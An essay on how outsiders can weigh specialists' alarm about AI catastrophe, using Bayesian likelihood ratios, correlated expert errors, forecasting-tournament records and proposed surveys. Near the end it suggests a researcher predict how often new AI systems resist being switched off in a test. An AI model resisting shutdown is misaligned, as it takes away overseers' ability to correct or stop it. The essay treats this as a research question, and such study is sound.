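Suppose a listener starts out 5% sure that AI will lead to catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. He then learns that a field of specialists is alarmed. He thinks such a field would exist with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.6 if it weren't, because a frightening argument can attract people even when it is unsound. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so his belief rises to about 7%.

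Now suppose someone picks able people without regard to their opinions and pays them to study the question. He thinks this panel would end up alarmed with probability 0.7 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't. The ratio is 7, and his belief rises to about 27%. He would also learn something if either group failed to raise an alarm:

| What the listener finds | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Ratio | His 5% becomes |
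|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarmed specialist field | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |
| No such field | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| An alarmed unselected panel | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 27% |
| A calm unselected panel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.7% |

The field's alarm shifts the listener's log-odds about a fifth as much as the panel's would, so he is discounting it by about four fifths.

These inputs are all invented, and the main dispute is over their values. A sceptic might say that an alarmed field would exist with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, so the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate stays at 5%. A safety researcher might reply that harmless technologies rarely keep hundreds of able people worried for years, and lower the probability to 0.2 for the case where the danger isn't real. The ratio is then 4.5, and the listener's estimate rises to 19%. Historical counts of false alarms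 don't settle this, because the two teams that attempted them got opposite answers.

The 5% also has to be the listener's estimate from before he heard about the specialists. If he based it partly on reading that many scientists are worried, he would be counting their worry twice.

### Better signals than a head count

In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased, or when he can't tell which are, and suggests that we are often in this position. A listener can still look for evidence that bias would have been unlikely to produce.

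The best evidence is an argument or experiment that outsiders can check, because then it hardly matters why anyone went into the field. But selection can still affect which experiments the listener hears about. Suppose researchers try 20 set-ups, each with a 5% chance of making a harmless system look dangerous by accident. The chance that at least one will do so is 64%, so a single alarming result means little unless the researchers also report the other 19.

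Agreement among people who came to the subject by different routes is the next best thing. When people's errors are correlated, averaging their estimates helps less than it seems to. The number of independent people they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ is 0.3 among 100 safety researchers, they are worth about three independent people. Ten people from ten different professions, with a ρ of 0.05, are worth about seven. Nobody has measured ρ for AI risk, but it is probably much higher within the field than between the field and its critics. This is a good reason to rely on whatever the two sides both accept. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, for example, sceptics and worried experts agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100.

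Changes of mind are useful evidence because they show what happened after people began studying AI risk, whatever they believed at the start. But the listener has to know how many people could have changed their minds. Suppose studying AI risk would convert 20% of doubters if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't. If someone picks 100 doubters in advance and 20 of them convert, that result is about 85 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the listener hears only that some eminent doubter has converted, that news is almost exactly as likely either way, because a group of 100 would nearly always produce at least one convert.

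Conversion stories can also be more persuasive than they should be. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues showed 727 American adults clips of a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had switched from opposing genetically modified crops to supporting them. Clips that mentioned his change of mind shifted attitudes more than a clip in which he only made the case for the crops. Viewers of the conversion clips thought his arguments were stronger, though they didn't trust him more. An argument isn't stronger because the speaker once rejected it, but a convert who explains what changed his mind may be giving people better reasons.

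Statements against interest can be very informative in principle. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) discusses a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, in which a leader can learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser. Suppose an engineer who badly wants to launch a product advises against it 40% of the time when it is dangerous and 5% of the time when it is safe. Her objection has a likelihood ratio of 8. A neutral colleague who objects to 80% of dangerous products and 20% of safe ones gives a ratio of 4. The engineer's approval is almost uninformative, however, because she approves most dangerous products too.

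When the subject is AI, people often disagree about the speaker's interest, as they do over chief executives' warnings. Smaller statements are easier to interpret, for example when a safety researcher reports that the behaviour she feared didn't appear in her own experiment.

### What track records can settle

Predictions with specific dates would be among the best signals if there were more of them, because a forecaster's motives can't change the result. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses some unusually old ones. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and well-educated generalists estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated which countries' borders would change.

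The researchers expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they studied, because doing so makes their knowledge look more valuable. But when nuclear proliferation specialists gave a country a better than even chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. They also missed fewer of the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers. Specialists on border disputes were no more accurate than the other forecasters, and both groups expected too few changes on average.

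The proliferation specialists had chosen their field too, so selection doesn't always lead to false alarms. But there were only four of these specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The specialists also put the risk of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, compared with 18% for the others, and scored better because there was no war. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking.

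The closest thing to a track record on AI risk comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises its 2025 report on the 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. They gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

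| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the four results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But general improvements in language models led to most of the results, so they are closer to one independent result than to four, and a ratio of about 3 seems more reasonable.

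The experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Perhaps specialists expect rapid progress in the technology they know best, and that expectation turned out to be more accurate for AI than for hydrogen.

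Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

Worried experts can fairly say that superforecasters were too slow to expect progress in AI. But the two sides disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do to the world, and a mathematics score doesn't bear on that. Sceptics can no longer say that superforecasters' greater accuracy settles the matter, because superforecasters weren't more accurate on these questions. The success of the "no change" rule doesn't help sceptics either. It did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and it would also be right to predict no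 catastrophe every year until one happened.

The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show that either worried or unworried people are better forecasters. This is about what we would expect with so few questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 3% chance and another gives each 0.38%, the two groups' median estimates for extinction from AI. Each disaster that fails to happen favours the calmer forecaster by a factor of only 1.03, so it would take about 86 of them to reach odds of 10 to 1. A single disaster would favour the worried forecaster by a factor of 8.

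AI progress has since surprised experts again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard set of programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it looked, because 33% meant solving five of 15 problems and earlier systems had already solved three between them.

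The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of nine, and if not, it will favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 1.09.

### Measuring the two effects

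Better studies would let listeners estimate the likelihood ratios instead of guessing them. To measure selection, researchers could survey computer science students at many universities every year and track who goes into AI safety. If one student in 200 does, they would need to survey 20,000 students to get 100 safety researchers. At $20 a response, each round would cost $400,000, most of it paid to students who never join the field. The survey might also get some students interested in AI risk, so researchers would be wise to mix the question in with others about unrelated dangers.

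Researchers could measure the effect of immersion by following people who left the field for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a partner's new job in another city, and checking whether their estimates of AI risk fall. This would be cheap, but a field of about 1,100 people may have only a few such departures a year. Some of those who leave will join AI companies, where new colleagues may lower their estimates.

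Paying randomly chosen researchers to study AI risk for six months would come closest to the unselected panel in the example. The organisers could invite people drawn at random from the author lists of machine-learning conferences, then randomly assign half of those who accept to study AI risk and the other half to study something unrelated. Unlike the people who read Field's short passages, participants would have time to raise objections and hear the replies. With 63 people in each group, each paid $100,000, the study would cost $12.6 million.

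Many researchers would still refuse the job, and those who accepted might already be curious about AI risk. Asking everyone for an estimate in the invitation would help reveal this, if those who refused still answered. Participants might also guess what answer the funder wanted. To keep the reading list balanced, the organisers could adapt Tetlock and colleagues' suggestion that rival camps take turns nominating forecasting questions that are hard for the other side.

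A survey with a high response rate would be much cheaper. If a share r of the people contacted reply, and a share s of those are worried, then the share of worried people among everyone contacted must lie between

r × s and r × s + (1 − r).

In the 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, 15% responded and 40% of respondents were worried, so the share worried among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. If 400 of 500 people replied to a new survey and 40% of them were worried, the range would be 32% to 52%, plus or minus about five points for chance. Paying those 400 people $400 each would cost $160,000, not much more than the $139,000 needed to pay $50 to each of the 2,778 people who replied in 2023. The organisers would have to telephone many of the 500 and might still not reach an 80% response rate. Such a survey would give a fairer picture of the profession as a whole,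 but it wouldn't separate selection from immersion.

Following the same people for years is practical. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Surveys can also easily go wrong. The institute had to revise the panel's first report after a reader found an error in how it had framed one of the questions.

### What a specialist and an outsider can do

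A worried specialist can help her listeners by telling them how much the evidence changed her mind, as well as what she now believes. If she puts the risk at 40%, that estimate includes whatever fear she brought into the field. But if, like the researcher in the earlier example, she cites experiments that justify multiplying the odds by four, a listener who starts at 5% can multiply his own odds by four and arrive at 17% without relying on her starting belief.

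An expert may also want to correct her own estimate. If she suspects that her colleagues have raised her odds by half, she would lower a 40% estimate to 31%. She should say that she has done this, because a listener who doesn't know may make the same correction again and end up at 23%.

Bias in how someone responds to evidence is easier to spot if she has committed herself in advance. Tetlock and colleagues propose "reputational bets", in which each side states before a study how likely it thinks the possible results are and how much each result would change its mind. A safety researcher could write down how often she expects the next generation of AI systems to resist being switched off in a particular test, and how much she would lower her estimate of catastrophe if they didn't, then give a copy to a colleague who disagrees with her.

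A dismissive outsider can also say what evidence would change his estimate of the risk. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration named a finding that would raise theirs tenfold. An outsider who can't think of any result that would raise his estimate probably hasn't considered the question very carefully.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish between the bias of a source and the point of view of the person judging it, since a Republican and a Democrat may treat the same Republican source differently. An outsider who has thought a lot about why safety researchers might be biased could ask why he finds their bias so easy to believe. He may also be resisting small adjustments to his estimate because he fears where they lead. But if he puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and accepts evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7, his estimate rises only to about 0.7%. He can still think a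 catastrophe very unlikely, though he may decide that even 0.7% is too high to ignore.

The listener could also read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Garfinkel's criticisms of the classic arguments, and write down which step of the argument he rejects and why. If he rejects a step because he thinks AI systems will never be capable enough, new systems may prove him wrong within a year or two.
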